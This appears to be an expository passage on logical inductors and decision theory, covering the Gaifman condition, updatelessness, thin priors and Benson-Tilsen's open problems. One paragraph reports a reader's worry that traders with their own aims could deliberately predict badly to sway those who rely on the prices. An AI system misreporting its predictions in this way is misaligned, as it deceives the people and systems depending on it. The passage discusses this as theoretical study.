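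The universal statement H is true but PA can't prove it, so its price stays below 1 in the limit, even though the price of every finite conjunction of its instances approaches 1. This violates the Gaifman condition, and Mercier and colleagues showed that every approximable prior that gives PA probability 1 does too. The consistency of PA is an example of such a statement. A logical inductor for PA becomes nearly certain that no PA proof of 0 = 1 has fewer than a million symbols, and the same holds for any other length. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this doesn't force the price of PA's consistency to be particularly high.

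No theorem determines how much the instances raise the price of H, and a small change to the construction can keep the price low forever. Add a seller that sells one share of H on every day when the price is clearly above 10 cents, and proportionally less as the price gets closer to 10 cents. Suppose it sells N shares in total. If H were false, which no proof ever rules out, the seller would have gained at least 0.1 · N dollars. The other traders can lose at most $2 in total, and the algorithm can choose its prices so that the combined gain, including the seller's, never exceeds $1. Therefore 0.1 · N is at most 3, so N is at most 30, and the price is clearly above 10 cents on at most 30 days.

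The seller can stop after 30 shares only if the price of H settles at 10 cents or lower. If H is true, the seller loses at most 90 cents a share, or $27 in total. That isn't enough to offset another trader's unlimited gains, so the market is still a logical inductor. A trader that also buys H below 10 cents makes the limit exactly 0.1. Both agents can then deduce every instance of H and end up where the strong agent started in the original test case. With other thresholds, the limit could be 0.001 or 0.999.

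Logical induction doesn't guarantee speed either. A logical inductor could set every price on day 23 to zero, because no finite number of bad days gives a trader unlimited gains. No program can calculate how long a theorem's price will take to come within a given distance of 1. If one could, another program could use it to decide which sentences are provable. It would search for a proof while checking whether the price came within each distance of 1 by the calculated deadline. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem has a limit below 1, so it would miss one of these deadlines.

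If an agent chooses to condition on an instance, the odds formula works as usual. But if φ(0) simply appears on the list of theorems, the price of H isn't guaranteed to rise that day. There is also no theorem showing that the strong agent stays ahead of the weak one. The rule therefore doesn't exclude the paradox.

Instances can still support a law if similar laws with true first instances have usually turned out to be true. Suppose a long series of universal statements have all passed their first ten checks, and PA eventually proves 99% of them and refutes the rest. If no efficient method can pick out the failures, the market's probability for each new statement in the series approaches 0.99. This follows from a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues about sequences of truths and falsehoods that look random. The theorem addresses the question, left open in section 3, of how often laws like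 H are true when their first instances are. However, it applies only to sentences that PA can prove or refute, and H isn't one of them.

### An agent that disagrees with its earlier self

Some researchers still want a fixed ignorant prior so that agents will later stand by their plans. In one example, you are offered a deal about a digit of π that nobody has computed. If the digit is odd, you are asked to pay $100. If it is even, you receive $10,000, but only if a reliable predictor expects that you would have paid had it been odd. Beforehand, you give each case a probability of 1/2, so being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. But once you have computed the digit and found that it is odd, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing.

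Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the computation, the agent has to give some weight to worlds in which the digit is even, and afterwards it ignores them. The earlier agent therefore has a reason to constrain what the later one does. If an ordinary coin decides the deal, a known remedy is updatelessness, in which the agent chooses a policy using a prior that it never updates. The policy specifies in advance what the agent will do after each possible observation.

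Applying the same remedy to the digit requires a prior that stays fixed while the agent does mathematics. Benson-Tilsen calls such a prior thin. As the agent computes it more precisely, the prior must not start to penalise worlds for violating new logical facts. The prior must also contain enough knowledge to predict the consequences of different policies, and the agent must be able to use the results of later computations.

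He contrasts this with an idea he attributes to Christiano, in which the agent computes a small prior once and then uses it to decide which computations to run next. Such an agent would be trivially stable, but one could say little about its behaviour except that it does whatever seemed best at the start.

Logical inductors don't provide a thin prior. Benson-Tilsen considers a related kind of market whose definition doesn't mention logic. If we condition it on the same few facts every day, the probability it assigns to a distant binary digit of π being 1 starts at about 1/2 and much later is almost 0 or almost 1. The price moves because the traders have had time to compute the digit and bet on it, not because the agent conditioned on it. This leaves no way to ask what probabilities the market would have assigned if the computation had come out differently.

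Eisenstat's prior comes closer, since a program can compute it more precisely without conditioning on any theorems. But under that prior, the instances in section 7 could hardly confirm a general law, so the prior is a poor guide to a policy's consequences.

A reader of Benson-Tilsen's post thinks the hidden learning is a problem even for an agent that only makes predictions, because some traders might have aims of their own and deliberately predict badly to influence whoever relies on the prices. They can't do this forever, but the guarantees of logical induction don't rule it out at any particular time.

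### Whether to update on computations

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent knows a bit b before a far more powerful predictor does. The agent can take $5 or $10. If b is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 if b had been 0.

| Policy | Payoff if b is 0 | Payoff if b is 1 | Average |
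|---|---|---|---|
| always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| take $5 if b is 0, $10 if b is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that bases its decisions on a logical inductor learns to take the $10 almost every time. When b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, and when b is 1, the agent can no longer change what it would have done if b had been 0. The post compares this with keeping a secret. If you sometimes refuse to answer harmless questions, people learn less from your refusal when you do have something to hide.

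An agent with an ordinary Bayesian prior could return to the beliefs it held before learning b and choose the better policy. A logical inductor has no such prior, an obstacle the post calls "no updatelessness for computations". Forum comments were still linking to the post in June and September 2025 and in January 2026.

One reply is that an agent should be updateless about observations but not about computations. Thinking clearly would then never leave it worse off by its own standards, and it would still cooperate in many situations where others predict its choices. It would lose money in deals like the one about the digit of π, but defenders of this view expect such deals to be rare. When they do arise, the agent could commit itself in advance.

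Critics object that bargaining might produce similar situations more often, because agents can gain by committing before they have thought things through. They also doubt that there is a sharp line between observing something and computing it. Defenders answer that there is one for any given agent, which observes whatever reaches it through its senses and computes whatever it works out internally. Another weakness of committing in advance is that the agent has to do so before it has done the relevant thinking, so it may commit to something it would have rejected on reflection. If it thinks first, it already has the information it wanted to ignore.
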